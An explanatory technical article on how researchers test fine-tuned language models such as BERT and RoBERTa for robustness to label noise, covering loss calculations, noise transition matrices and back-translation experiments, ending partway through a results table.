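# Testing how fine-tuned language models withstand label noise in their training data

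## What label noise is and how fine-tuning takes it in

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a machine-learning model's training data, such as a positive film review marked negative, a spam message filed as ordinary mail, or a worked sum with the wrong answer. Few large datasets are free of it. Language models meet it mainly during fine-tuning, when a developer uses labelled examples to adapt a general model to a particular task. Researchers test its effect by deliberately corrupting some of the labels, fine-tuning a model on the resulting data, and measuring how far its performance falls. A model is robust to label noise if the fall is small.

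### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Developers build a language model in two stages, pre-training and fine-tuning. In pre-training, they run a very large amount of ordinary text through the model, hide part of it, and adjust the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output) until it predicts the hidden part well. Nobody has to label the data, because the hidden text is the right answer. Generative models such as the GPT family learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Encoders learn to fill gaps using the words on both sides. The best-known encoder is BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, selecting 15% of the tokens in each passage for it to predict.

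Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained parameters and continues training on a much smaller set of examples, each paired with the answer the developer wants. To make BERT sort film reviews into positive and negative, a developer puts a special marker token in front of each review and takes the vector (list of numbers) that the last layer produces at that position. In the smaller version of BERT, this vector has 768 entries. A new output layer, the classifier head, multiplies this vector by a row of weights for each class to get that class's score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With two classes, the head has 1,536 weights, compared with about 110 million parameters in the encoder.

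Devlin and colleagues updated all of those parameters during fine-tuning, so each label, right or wrong, affected weights throughout the network. But Jurafsky and Martin (2026) observe in *Masked Language Models* that small changes, often only to the last few layers, usually give reasonable accuracy. RoBERTa, a descendant of BERT with somewhat different pre-training, takes a classifier head in the same way.

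Generative models use labelled data differently. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects instructions or questions, pairs each with a written answer that serves as the label, and continues training with the next-token objective. Jurafsky and Martin's *Post-training* (2025) describes how developers produce many of these pairs by putting older labelled datasets into templates, so that a review and its label become a question about the reviewer's opinion and a short reply. A wrong label in the old dataset then becomes a wrong answer in the new one. A 2026 Georgia Tech lecture on post-training contrasts the objective next-token targets of pre-training with the human judgement behind fine-tuning examples, which it describes as "noisy and subjective".

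Updating every parameter of a very large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. Most of a network's parameters sit in large matrices. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes these and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to selected ones. A layer with the frozen matrix W₀ then computes with W₀ + BA, and training changes only A and B. A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, while at rank 8, where B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the two added matrices have 12,288 in total. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pre-trained model. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the trained part can be as little as 0.01% of the whole.

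LoRA changes neither the labels nor the training objective, so a wrong answer still pushes A and B the wrong way. But LoRA restricts how the model can change, and it is reasonable to guess that fewer adjustable numbers leave less room for storing individual mistakes. This would apply to low ranks at best, because Hu and colleagues point out that raising the rank brings LoRA close to full fine-tuning.

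### What a wrong label does to the loss

After each example the training program computes how badly the model did. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label in the dataset:

loss = −ln p(label)

The formula contains the dataset's label, and nothing in it refers to the truth. Suppose a review is positive and the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95. If the dataset also has it as positive, the loss is −ln 0.95, about 0.05. If someone has flipped the label to negative, the loss is −ln 0.05, about 3.0. The gap widens as the model gets better at the task:

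| Probability the model gives the right class | Loss if the label is correct | Loss if the label is flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

If ten of 100 such reviews have flipped labels and a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the correct class for every review, the ten wrong labels account for about 87% of the total loss.

Training moves the parameters according to the slope of the loss (its gradient), which differs less between correct and flipped labels than the loss itself does. For softmax with cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to a class's score is the model's probability for that class, minus one if that class is the label in the dataset. In the example, the gradient from a correct label has size 0.05 and raises the score for "positive", while the gradient from a flipped label has size 0.95 and lowers it, so it takes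 nineteen correct labels to offset one flipped label. If labels are flipped at random and the model cannot tell the affected reviews from the others, training at a noise level of 5% (5% of labels wrong) settles where the model gives the right class a probability of 0.95. More generally, in a two-class task with noise level η, the average loss is lowest when that probability is 1 − η. At 10% noise the model ends up at 0.90, less confident than it would be without noise but still choosing the right class every time.

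When a generative model learns to write text, the training program computes the same loss for each token and adds it up over the answer. Suppose the reference answer is "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and the model gives each of the first five words a probability of 0.95 and "Sydney" a probability of 0.05. The last word then contributes 92% of the loss. Most of a wrong answer can be good text, which is one reason a noise level is hard to define for generative tasks, a difficulty Zhu (2025) notes in *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing*.

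*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) showed that a learner can overcome random label errors when most labels are correct. It studied a learner that receives yes-or-no labels, each reversed independently with a fixed probability η below one half. A rule that is wrong on a share d of cases disagrees with these labels at the rate η + d(1 − 2η), which is lowest for the true rule, where d is zero. At 20% noise, the true rule disagrees with 20% of the labels and a rule that is wrong on 5% of cases disagrees with 23%, so a learner with enough examples can tell them apart. The gap closes as η approaches one half, and the number of examples that guarantees success grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², so going from 20% to 40% noise multiplies it by nine. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, credits Angluin and Laird with the first treatment of label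 noise in learning theory and notes that their model became a common set-up for experiments.

The theorem concerns a learner that has a finite list of rules and picks the one that disagrees least with the data. A large neural network has more freedom. At 10% noise, a model that gives every correct class a probability of 0.90 has an average loss of about 0.33. It can only lower this further by treating individual reviews differently and giving the wrong answer on the mislabelled ones. This is called memorisation, which means fitting single training examples, mistakes included, in a way that does not carry over to new texts. Zhu notes that deep networks, trained for long enough, can bring the training loss close to zero on arbitrary data. Overfitting is the broader term for any case where a model keeps improving on its training data while its performance on new data stalls or gets worse.

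The usual defence is early stopping, which needs a validation set: labelled examples that the developer keeps out of training and uses to choose settings. The developer scores the model on this set at intervals and keeps the version with the best score, even if the training loss is still falling. This works against label noise to the extent that the model learns the general pattern before it memorises the mistakes. It also depends on the validation labels, which most research on label noise assumes are clean. Zhu doubts that this assumption is practical.

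### Where wrong labels come from

Frénay and Verleysen (2014), in *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, distinguish an item's true class from its observed label, which is the label recorded in the dataset. Label noise affects only the observed label. For a fine-tuned generative model, label noise also includes incorrect reference answers. The noise level is the share of training examples with a wrong label. Outside experiments it is usually unknown, because anyone who had all the true labels would train on those instead.

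Annotators make some errors because they are tired, careless or lack expertise. Expert labelling is slow and expensive, so many projects hire crowd workers, who are cheaper but less reliable. Other errors occur because the text is ambiguous or the annotator sees too little context to decide. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026), a study of Russian text collections, suggests that the language's free word order, rich word forms and many homonyms may make annotators' mistakes more likely. People also record wrong labels by accident, for example by marking a wanted email as spam with a stray click.

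Automatic labelling makes more regular mistakes. Zhu describes a news dataset whose makers labelled an article "World news" if it contained any term from a list of countries, capitals, major cities and global organisations. That rule would mislabel a match report from Paris and every similar report. Labelling by rules, word lists or databases is called weak supervision. Increasingly, a language model writes the class labels or whole reference answers, and the model fine-tuned on them inherits the labeller's mistakes.

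The source of the noise determines whether errors fall evenly over all classes, mostly between two classes that people confuse, or on particular kinds of text. The calculation above, in which correct labels outweigh flipped ones, assumed that nothing in a review's text showed whether its label was wrong. The Paris rule breaks that assumption because its errors depend on a word in the text, and a model that learns the rule will repeat its mistakes on new articles.

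### What the term leaves out

Text noise is damage to the input that leaves the label unchanged, such as typing errors, broken grammar, or a clumsy paraphrase. Frénay and Verleysen call the general form feature noise and distinguish it from label noise. But text noise can also make a label wrong. If a paraphrase of "not a bad film" drops "not", the review now reads as negative while its label is still "positive".

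Frénay and Verleysen count honest disagreement between annotators as a source of label noise, giving the example of heart specialists who seldom agree on the exact boundaries of patterns in an electrocardiogram. This makes sense when a true answer exists and the experts are approximating it. It makes less sense for a question such as whether a joke is offensive. If three of five annotators find the joke offensive, treating the majority label as the truth counts two considered opinions as errors, so a dataset can show a high noise level even though nobody made a mistake. Experiments that flip labels avoid this problem by treating the original labels as correct, but for the same reason their results carry over poorly to tasks where people reasonably disagree.

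Deliberate poisoning, in which an attacker chooses the wrong labels, is also a separate problem. Random errors partly cancel, while an attacker can place every error where it does the most damage. Angluin and Laird's result allows random noise at any rate below one half. They contrast this with a 1987 result by Kearns and Li, which shows that for a very wide class of problems, no learner can reliably get its error rate below 5% if an adversary controls 5% or more of the examples. A model that tolerates 20% random label flips may therefore still be easy to poison.

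### The basic experiment

Most tests of robustness to label noise follow one plan.

1. Take a dataset with labels that the field trusts, and divide it into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
2. Corrupt the training labels at several levels, for instance 10%, 20% and 40%, and keep one untouched copy.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same pre-trained model on each version, with the same settings.
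4. Score every resulting model on the clean test set, whose labels nobody has corrupted.
5. Compare each score with that of the model fine-tuned on the untouched copy.

The test labels have to stay clean because the test measures how well the model learned the task. A perfect model would score only 80% on a two-class test set with a fifth of its labels flipped. The comparison in the last step matters just as much. If one model falls from 94% accuracy to 90% at some noise level and another falls from 88% to 87%, the second is more robust even though the first is still the better classifier.

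Careful researchers also repeat each run several times, because a difference of a point or two between noise levels may otherwise be due to chance. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning the larger version of BERT on small datasets was sometimes unstable, so they restarted it with the data in a different order and a freshly initialised head.

Injecting errors with a program lets the experimenter set the noise level and attribute any fall in the score to those errors. But a program's errors may not resemble an annotator's, so *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), which studies classifiers that learn from a language model's labels, treats injected noise as only a stand-in for real labelling errors. How closely injected errors match real ones depends on how the program chooses which labels to change and what to change them to.

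## Flipping labels at a chosen rate

A program that injects label noise needs a noise level η and a rule for picking each new label. The rule determines the type of noise, and at the same noise level, a model can be almost unharmed under one rule but learn the wrong labels under another.

### Types of noise and the transition matrix

Uniform noise treats all wrong classes alike. With k classes, a label stays correct with probability 1 − η, and the k − 1 wrong classes share the rest equally:

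P(recorded label j | true class i) = 1 − η if j = i, and η/(k − 1) for every other j

Single-flip noise gives each class one fixed wrong partner:

P(recorded label j | true class i) = 1 − η if j = i, η if j is the partner of i, and 0 for every other j

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, injected both types of flip into text collections. They compare these flips to the mistakes of crowd workers who answer at random or favour options near the top of a list.

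Uniform and single-flip noise are both class-dependent, which means that the chance of each wrong label depends on the true class and on nothing else in the text. A transition matrix T can therefore hold all the chances. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of class i carries the label j, and each row adds up to one. This is the matrix for four news topics at 40% uniform noise:

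| True class | World | Sport | Business | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 60% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Sport | 13.3% | 60% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Business | 13.3% | 13.3% | 60% | 13.3% |
| Technology | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 60% |

For single-flip noise at the same level, with Business flipping to Technology, the Business row would read 0%, 0%, 60%, 40%. Any other matrix whose rows add up to 100% also describes class-dependent noise. *An Effective Label Noise Model for DNN Text Classification* (2019) compared uniform flips with flips that had the same error rate in every class but divided the errors among the wrong classes in random proportions. (Its matrix has the true classes in the columns, so anyone reusing a published matrix should check which way round it is.)

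Instance-dependent noise needs a separate matrix for each text x, with entries E(x)ᵢⱼ = P(recorded label j | true class i, text x). For example, a plainly positive review may have a 2% chance of the wrong label, while a sarcastic positive review has a 45% chance. Averaging over all the texts gives an ordinary transition matrix, but the average doesn't show which texts are more likely to be mislabeled.

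### Why the right label usually stays in front

Under 40% uniform noise, about 60 of 100 sport articles keep the label "Sport", and each of the three wrong labels appears on about 13. At 70% noise most labels are wrong, but "Sport" is still the most common, with 30 articles against about 23 for each wrong label. A model that learns the most common label for this kind of article therefore still answers "Sport".

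When errors are spread evenly over the other k − 1 classes, the correct label remains the most common as long as 1 − η > η/(k − 1), or η < (k − 1)/k. The limit is 50% for two classes, 75% for four and 90% for ten. Under single-flip noise, all the errors for a given class go to one other class, so the condition is 1 − η > η and the limit is 50% regardless of the number of classes.

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) tested the limit for uniform noise in simulations. A simple two-class model and a small ten-class image network both stayed close to the best possible accuracy as the noise rose. Accuracy then dropped sharply at 50% noise for the two-class model and 90% for the ten-class network, as the formula predicts.

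All of this supposes that each article clearly belongs to one topic. Suppose instead that informed readers would file a report on a chip maker's profits under Business 55% of the time and under Technology 45%. The best prediction is Business. If p is the probability of a class for this text and q is the share of recorded labels that name it, uniform noise gives

q = η/(k − 1) + (1 − ηk/(k − 1)) × p

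The first term is the same for every class, and the factor in front of p is positive below the limit, so the classes keep their order. At 40% noise, Business gets 39.0% of the labels and Technology 34.3%. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) used this relation in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* to prove that, with unlimited data, suitable neural networks reach the best possible accuracy under uniform noise without countermeasures against the noise.

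Single-flip noise can reverse the order of two classes at rates well below its limit. If Business flips to Technology and Technology flips to World, both at 40%, Business keeps 60% of its 55%, or 33% of the labels. Technology keeps 27% and gains 22% from Business, for a total of 49%. A model that learns these labels perfectly will classify the report as Technology.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues proved that if every text has exactly one possible class, the best prediction stays the same whenever the largest entry in each row of the matrix is on the diagonal. They also proved that if texts can be ambiguous, only noise that spreads its errors evenly over the wrong classes leaves the best prediction unchanged for every possible dataset. The noise level may differ from text to text as long as the spread stays even.

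Unequal rates also do harm when there are only two classes. Priebe and colleagues restate a 1992 result by Lugosi that a model ignoring the noise can make twice as many errors as the best possible one if 10% of one class and 30% of the other are flipped. A developer who knew the rates could correct for them. But *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proved that when the rates are unknown and may differ by class, noisy data determine the best classifier only if there are two equally common classes.

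### What the argument assumes

The claim that random flips leave the best prediction unchanged depends on three assumptions: the model has enough data, the flips do not depend on the text, and the model does not memorise the labels.

The amount of data matters because the right label's lead shrinks as the noise rises. With four classes, the lead is 47 percentage points at 40% uniform noise and under seven at 70%. Suppose a model judges a kind of article by counting the labels on similar training articles. It needs about 10 such articles at 40% noise and about 480 at 70% for the right label's expected lead over any one wrong label to reach two standard deviations. With fewer, a wrong label will often lead by chance.

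Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, gave an early and much-cited demonstration of how far extra data can offset label noise. They kept every clean example and added copies with random labels, rather than flipping existing labels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network scored above 90% on clean test images with 100 randomly labelled examples for each clean one. Because the random labels came from all ten classes, some were correct by chance, so about 11 in every 101 labels were correct. That is a noise level of 89%, just below the 90% limit. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when random ones outnumbered them ten to one, and about 10,000 at fifty to one.

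Flipping labels harms learning more than dilution, which adds wrongly labeled examples but keeps every correct one. Flipping 40% of 10,000 labels removes 4,000 correct examples, and Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples hurt learning more than adding wrong ones. They also trained their networks from scratch on images, so their figures do not carry over to a fine-tuned language model.

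If the flips depend on the text, a low overall noise level can hide a group of texts where most labels are wrong. For example, if 120 of 1,000 film reviews are sarcastic, and a labeller gets 100 of those wrong and all the others right, the noise level is 10%. A model that learns the most common label for each kind of review will misjudge every sarcastic review, and its error rate on new reviews will be 12%. More data of the same kind would not help. With 10% random flips, the error rate could have been zero. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) therefore requires the two flip rates of a two-class task to add up to less than one for each individual text, not just on average. Among the sarcastic reviews, they add up to about 1.67 if both classes have the same flip rate.

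The argument fails for a model that memorises every training label, even when the flips are random and the data plentiful, because it need not predict the most common label. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, argued that such a network reproduces the transition matrix on new data, labelling a clean test example of class i as j with probability Tᵢⱼ. At 40% uniform noise, its accuracy on clean data would be 60%, even though the most common label is still the correct one.

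In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) saw the same behaviour when they relabelled 30% of the cats as objects and trained an image network to tell animals from objects. Once the network fitted its training set perfectly, it classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects but rarely did so for other animals. By the majority argument, it should have made no errors on cats, since 70% of their labels were correct. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues observed that BERT also memorises wrong labels if it is trained for long enough.

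### Confusable-pair noise

Annotators seldom confuse classes at random. They are more likely to mislabel a customer's message about logging in as "password problem" than as "billing". Confusable-pair noise imitates this by flipping labels from each class to the wrong class that trained models most often predict for it.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* built its single-flip noise using four models trained on clean labels. For each correct answer, it averaged the probabilities that the models gave to each wrong answer and chose the wrong answer with the highest average as the partner. On ordered scales, such as three levels of urgency, only neighbouring levels could be partners. It then replaced the chosen share of correct answers with their partners. This resembles the chip-maker example, since the flips add to a class that was already the runner-up. The noise reduced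 accuracy more than uniform noise at the same level.

Two details of this design make the comparison harder to interpret. The program chose the partners based on the models' mistakes on the test examples, which can only make the noise look more harmful on those examples. It also left out a run with fixed but randomly chosen partners, so there is no way to tell how much of the damage came from concentrating the errors on one class and how much from that class being easy to confuse.

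Rolnick and colleagues ran a similar comparison on MNIST, tilting the random labels towards the digits a network most often confused, towards those it least often confused, or towards digits in random order. The network stayed accurate under all three as long as the correct label remained slightly more common than any other, and the random tilt hurt slightly more than the tilt towards confused digits. One likely reason for the difference is that most handwritten digits are unambiguous, so there were few borderline cases where the flips could change the network's answer. Customer messages are probably more ambiguous.

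### Nominal and realised noise levels

The nominal noise level is the share of wrong labels the experimenter asked for, and the realised level is the share of labels that are actually wrong. Several ordinary programming choices make the two differ.

The most common cause is drawing the new label from all the classes, including the correct one. A program told to relabel 40% of a four-class set in this way will put back the right label a quarter of the time, so only 30% of the labels end up wrong. In general the realised level is the nominal level times (k − 1)/k:

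| Classes | Nominal level | Realised level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 40% | 30% |
| 10 | 40% | 36% |

Two studies that both report 40% noise on a two-class task may differ by a factor of two in the share of labels they make wrong. Switching 40% of the labels to the other class makes 40% wrong, while redrawing 40% at random from both classes makes only about 20% wrong. If every label is redrawn uniformly at random from k classes, an average of (k − 1)/k are wrong and the labels carry no information.

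If the program makes an independent random draw for each example to decide whether to flip its label, the number of flips varies by chance. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, nominal rates of 10%, 20% and 40% produced 263, 548 and 1,103 wrong labels among 2,818 training rows, or 9.3%, 19.4% and 39.1%. These gaps are small, but smaller training sets tend to have larger ones. With 143 rows, a nominal 10% will usually come out between 5% and 15%. An experimenter can avoid this by flipping exactly 14 rows chosen at random and, if the classes are of unequal size, by fixing the number of flips in each class.

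All three counts fell short because the program drew one random number between 0 and 1 for each row and used it at every noise level, flipping the row's label if the number was below that level. A row with the number 0.07 had a wrong answer at all three levels, while a row with 0.15 was still correct at 10% and wrong at 20% and 40%. Each set of corrupted rows therefore contains the smaller sets. This makes the levels easier to compare, because going from 20% to 40% adds new errors and keeps the existing ones. However, an unrepresentative selection affects every level, so the experimenter should repeat the whole series with new random numbers. The study ran each noisy setting only once.

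Mistakes in the original labels change the noise level too. If 5% of the labels in a two-class set were already wrong and a program flips 20% at random, it corrects some of the old errors by accident, and the actual noise level is 23%. Finally, some studies add noise to the validation set as well as the training set, including *An Effective Label Noise Model for DNN Text Classification* and the work of Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues. Noisy validation labels can change which model is selected, even if the training set stays the same.

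### Flipping generated answers

A generative model's label is a piece of text, so there is no list of wrong classes to draw from. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) corrupted 20%, 30% and 40% of the examples, using a different rule for each of its three tasks. For sentiment, it swapped "positive" and "negative". For questions about a passage, it replaced the correct answer with a random answer from elsewhere in the training set. For English-to-French translation, it replaced the reference with an unrelated French sentence.

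The same percentage of noise is more severe in some tasks than in others. In the sentiment task every error supports the same wrong answer, so 40% is close to the limit of one half. Random answers and unrelated sentences rarely agree with one another, so any one wrong answer is unlikely to become more common than the right one, and the majority argument would allow much higher noise levels. These errors are also unusually crude. A random answer to a question about a person may well be a date, which a model may discount more easily than the wrong person's name.

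A transition matrix can still be defined for single tokens. *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (2025) defines one for each position in a text, with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and assumes that the earlier tokens are unchanged. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each matrix has 2.5 billion entries, so it is useful for reasoning about noise but far too large for an experimenter to fill in by hand.

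Noise can enter answers that include intermediate steps in different ways. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, corrupted step-by-step solutions to problems that a simple algorithm can solve. Static noise changes parts of a finished solution. Dynamic noise is added while the algorithm is working out the solution, so later steps build on the error. For the sum 12 + 7 + 5, a solution with static noise might read "12 + 7 = 18, 19 + 5 = 24", and one with dynamic noise "12 + 7 = 18, 18 + 5 = 23". Havrilla and Iyer found that fine-tuned models tolerated high levels of static noise extremely well but struggled with lower levels of dynamic noise. They varied both the share of solutions with errors and the amount of error in each, and for long answers a single noise level cannot describe both.

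### Building noise that depends on the example

Experimenters can't write a separate transition matrix for every text, so they usually create instance-dependent noise with a labeller that makes mistakes. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) describes the general form, in which each simulated labeller assigns an example a probability for each class and the program draws the recorded label from those probabilities. Hard examples receive more wrong labels because their probabilities are more spread out.

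One way to obtain such labellers is to train a varied pool of classifiers and, for each example, record the answer of one picked at random. Gu and colleagues built a widely used set of this kind from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, in versions with about 11%, 19% and 48% of the labels wrong. They raised the noise level by using worse classifiers. The disadvantages are that the kind of labeller changes along with the amount of noise, and that the reason a given photograph was mislabelled is unknown.

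*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, June 2026) creates label noise by corrupting the examples and leaving the labellers unchanged. Its method, Corruption-Induced Label Noise (CILN), starts from a clean, correctly labelled dataset and degrades every example by a known type and amount of corruption, such as blur, fog or low contrast for photographs and missing or wrongly scaled values for tables. A pool of four or five different models then classifies the degraded examples. CILN stores the average of their probabilities and, when an experiment needs a single label, uses the answer of one model chosen at random. It can attach that label to the clean original, which produces label noise alone, or to the degraded example, which also leaves the input corrupted.

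The program can first discard every example that any of the models gets wrong before it is corrupted, so that all remaining errors come from the corruption. With light frost on the photographs, this lowers the noise level from 10.1% to 2.8%.

The experimenter sets the severity and then has to measure the resulting noise level. It ranged from 8.3% to 75.0% across the 45 CIFAR-10 settings, and from 14.7% to 26.3% across the 15 settings for a table of census records. To check that the noise depends on the example, Islam and colleagues measured how far each example's label probabilities lie from the average of its class. This distance would be zero if the noise depended only on the class, and it was above zero in all their settings. It often stopped rising or fell at high severity, because heavy damage makes all the photographs in a class look equally unclear. Errors then tend to concentrate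 in one class. For example, strong random speckle raised the share of photographs labelled "frog" by 22 percentage points.

That pile-up affects methods that filter out wrong labels. Co-Teaching trains two networks that pass each other the examples with the lowest loss, on the assumption that wrong labels are harder to fit. Islam and colleagues applied it to two training sets with nearly the same noise level. It reached 65.8% accuracy when trained on the labels from Gu and colleagues' weaker classifiers (47.8% wrong) and 44.9% when trained on the speckle labels (49.2% wrong). Without a filter, the gap was much smaller (63.3% and 60.6%).

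The results depend on the pool of models, since other models might favour other classes, and Islam and colleagues tested CILN only on images and tables. The method could in principle work for text, with typing errors or deleted sentences in place of fog. Agro and Aldarmaki's *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* took its wrong labels from people. It used collections that several rounds of crowd workers had annotated, and built training sets with 10%, 20% and 30% noise from the workers' differing answers. The errors therefore fall on texts that people did label differently, but this approach works only for collections with several annotations per text, and some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreement.

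## Back-translation with a sampling temperature as a source of noise

A translation program can also produce noisy training data. Back-translation means translating a text into another language and then back, which usually yields a paraphrase. For example, "a dull film" may go into German and come back as "a boring movie". The experimenter gives the paraphrase the same label as the original and adds it to the training set. The sampling temperature controls how often the program picks less likely words, so raising it makes the paraphrases more varied and less faithful.

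Gunel, Du and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021, to test whether a new training loss resists noise better than cross-entropy. Unlike label flipping, the method damages the texts and leaves the labels unchanged, so a label becomes wrong only if the translation changes a text's meaning so much that the label no longer fits.

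### What the temperature does to a translation

A translation model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score u, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The temperature T divides the scores first:

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T)

A temperature below 1 moves probability towards the tokens that were already likely, as *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) explains. Suppose three words have the scores 2, 1 and 0:

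| T | Top word | Second word | Third word | Chance of picking the top word 20 times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96.4% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 77.1% | 18.5% | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 69.6% | 22.9% | 7.5% | 0.07% |

If every word in a 20-word sentence had these scores, on average fewer than one word would differ from the model's first choice at T = 0.3, and about six would at T = 0.9. Back-translation samples twice, and the second translation can't recover what the first one lost. Real vocabularies also have tens of thousands of entries, so the unlikely words can have a sizeable combined probability even if each is rare.

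Sampling a model's second choice of word usually does no harm, as when it picks "movie" instead of "film". *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) studied mathematical reasoning and traced the accuracy lost at high temperatures to wrong choices at a few sensitive positions. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict those positions, so that the model takes its top word there and samples freely elsewhere. In a film review, "not" is probably at a sensitive position and "film" is not, so a single unlucky choice can reverse the correct label even though most choices leave it unchanged.

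In *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018), Edunov and colleagues measured how far sampling moves a translation away from ordinary text. They used back-translation in an older, one-way sense, translating German sentences into English and training an English-to-German translator on the pairs. They measured the perplexity of the English with a language model; perplexity is higher for text that is harder for the model to predict. English written by people scored 75. Beam search, which looks for the most probable translation, scored 72, and sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities (T = 1) scored 500. One sampled translation of a sentence about fairness began with "Mr President", which has no counterpart in the German.

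Feng, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *CHARD*, translated explanations of health conditions into French and back at temperatures from 0.4 to 0.9. They measured each paraphrase's similarity to its original by shared words and by BERT's vectors, and both measures fell as the temperature rose. One original says that oily or irritating personal care products clog pores and cause acne. At T = 0.5 the paraphrase keeps this meaning. At 0.7 the products "block acne pores", and at 0.9 they have become disinfectants "freezing your pores". A sentence about stress and multiple sclerosis came back at 0.9 as a statement about a hospital in Vancouver.

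The same sampling temperature degrades some models' output more than others'. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) found the output of their English–French models barely readable at T = 1. *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that with GPT-3.5, a much larger general model, text similarity and accuracy on exam questions began to fall quickly only above 1.0. Repeating a noise test with a newer translator at the same temperatures would therefore probably produce cleaner paraphrases.

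### How the test works

Gunel and colleagues took three tasks from GLUE, a collection of English-language tests. In SST-2, the model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In MNLI, it decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The procedure was the same for each task:

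1. Draw 100 labelled examples at random from the training data, keeping the classes in their original proportions. Repeat this ten times to get ten training sets.
2. Translate the examples into German and back with models built for the 2018 WMT translation competition, sampling at T = 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.
3. Make three paraphrases of each example, give them the original's label, and add them to the 100 originals.
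4. Fine-tune RoBERTa-Large on the resulting 400 examples, once with cross-entropy alone and once with the new loss.
5. Choose the settings and the stopping point on about 500 clean validation examples, then score the model on a clean test set.

The comparison run used only the 100 originals. Gunel and colleagues describe a higher temperature as a higher noise level, but temperature does not measure the share of wrong labels. The originals keep their labels and make up a quarter of the augmented set, so if a share s of the paraphrases no longer fit their labels, the noise level is 0.75 × s. If a fifth of the paraphrases had changed class, 15% of the labels would be wrong.

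### The contrastive loss

The new loss is a weighted average of two parts:

loss = (1 − λ) × cross-entropy + λ × contrastive term

The contrastive term compares the examples in a training batch with one another. For each example i, it takes every other example j with the same label and computes

−ln [ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ/τ) ]

where k runs over all the other examples in the batch, and then averages over the j. Here z is the vector that the encoder produces for a text, scaled to length one, so zᵢ·zⱼ is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The term is small when texts with the same label lie close together and texts with different labels lie far apart.

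Gunel and colleagues also call τ a temperature. Like T, it divides scores inside a softmax, but T is applied when the translation model generates the training texts, whereas τ is applied during fine-tuning, where a lower value focuses the loss on texts that are hard to separate. The best models nearly always used τ = 0.3 and λ = 0.9. This value of τ is unrelated to the T = 0.3 used to sample some of the translations.

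A wrong label also distorts the contrastive term. In a batch of 16 with eight examples per label, a mislabelled text has seven partners from the wrong class, and training pulls it towards all of them. Each of those seven has six correct partners and one wrong one, so averaging may limit the damage to the rest of the class, though less so as the noise level rises.

### What Gunel and colleagues found

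The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The figures in brackets are the change from the same method's score on the 100 originals.

| Task and loss | Originals only | T = 0.3 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, cross-entropy | 91.1 | 92.0 (+0.9) | 91.4 (+0.3) | 91.7 (+0.6) | 90.0 (−1.1) |
| SST-2, with contrastive term | 92.8 | 92.6 (−0.2) | 91.5 (−1.3) | 91.2 (−1.6) | 91.5 (−1.3) |
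| QNLI, cross-entropy | 81.9 | 81.1 (−0.8) | 80.0 (−1.9) | 78.9 (−3.0) | 75.9 (−6.0) |
| QNLI, with contrastive term | 82.5 | 82.7 (+0.2) | 81.9 (−0.6) | 81.3 (−1.2) | 80.1 (−2.4) |
| MNLI, cross-entropy | 59.2 | 54.0 (−5.2) | 55.3 (−3.9) | 54.6 (−4.6) | 47.0 (−12.2) |
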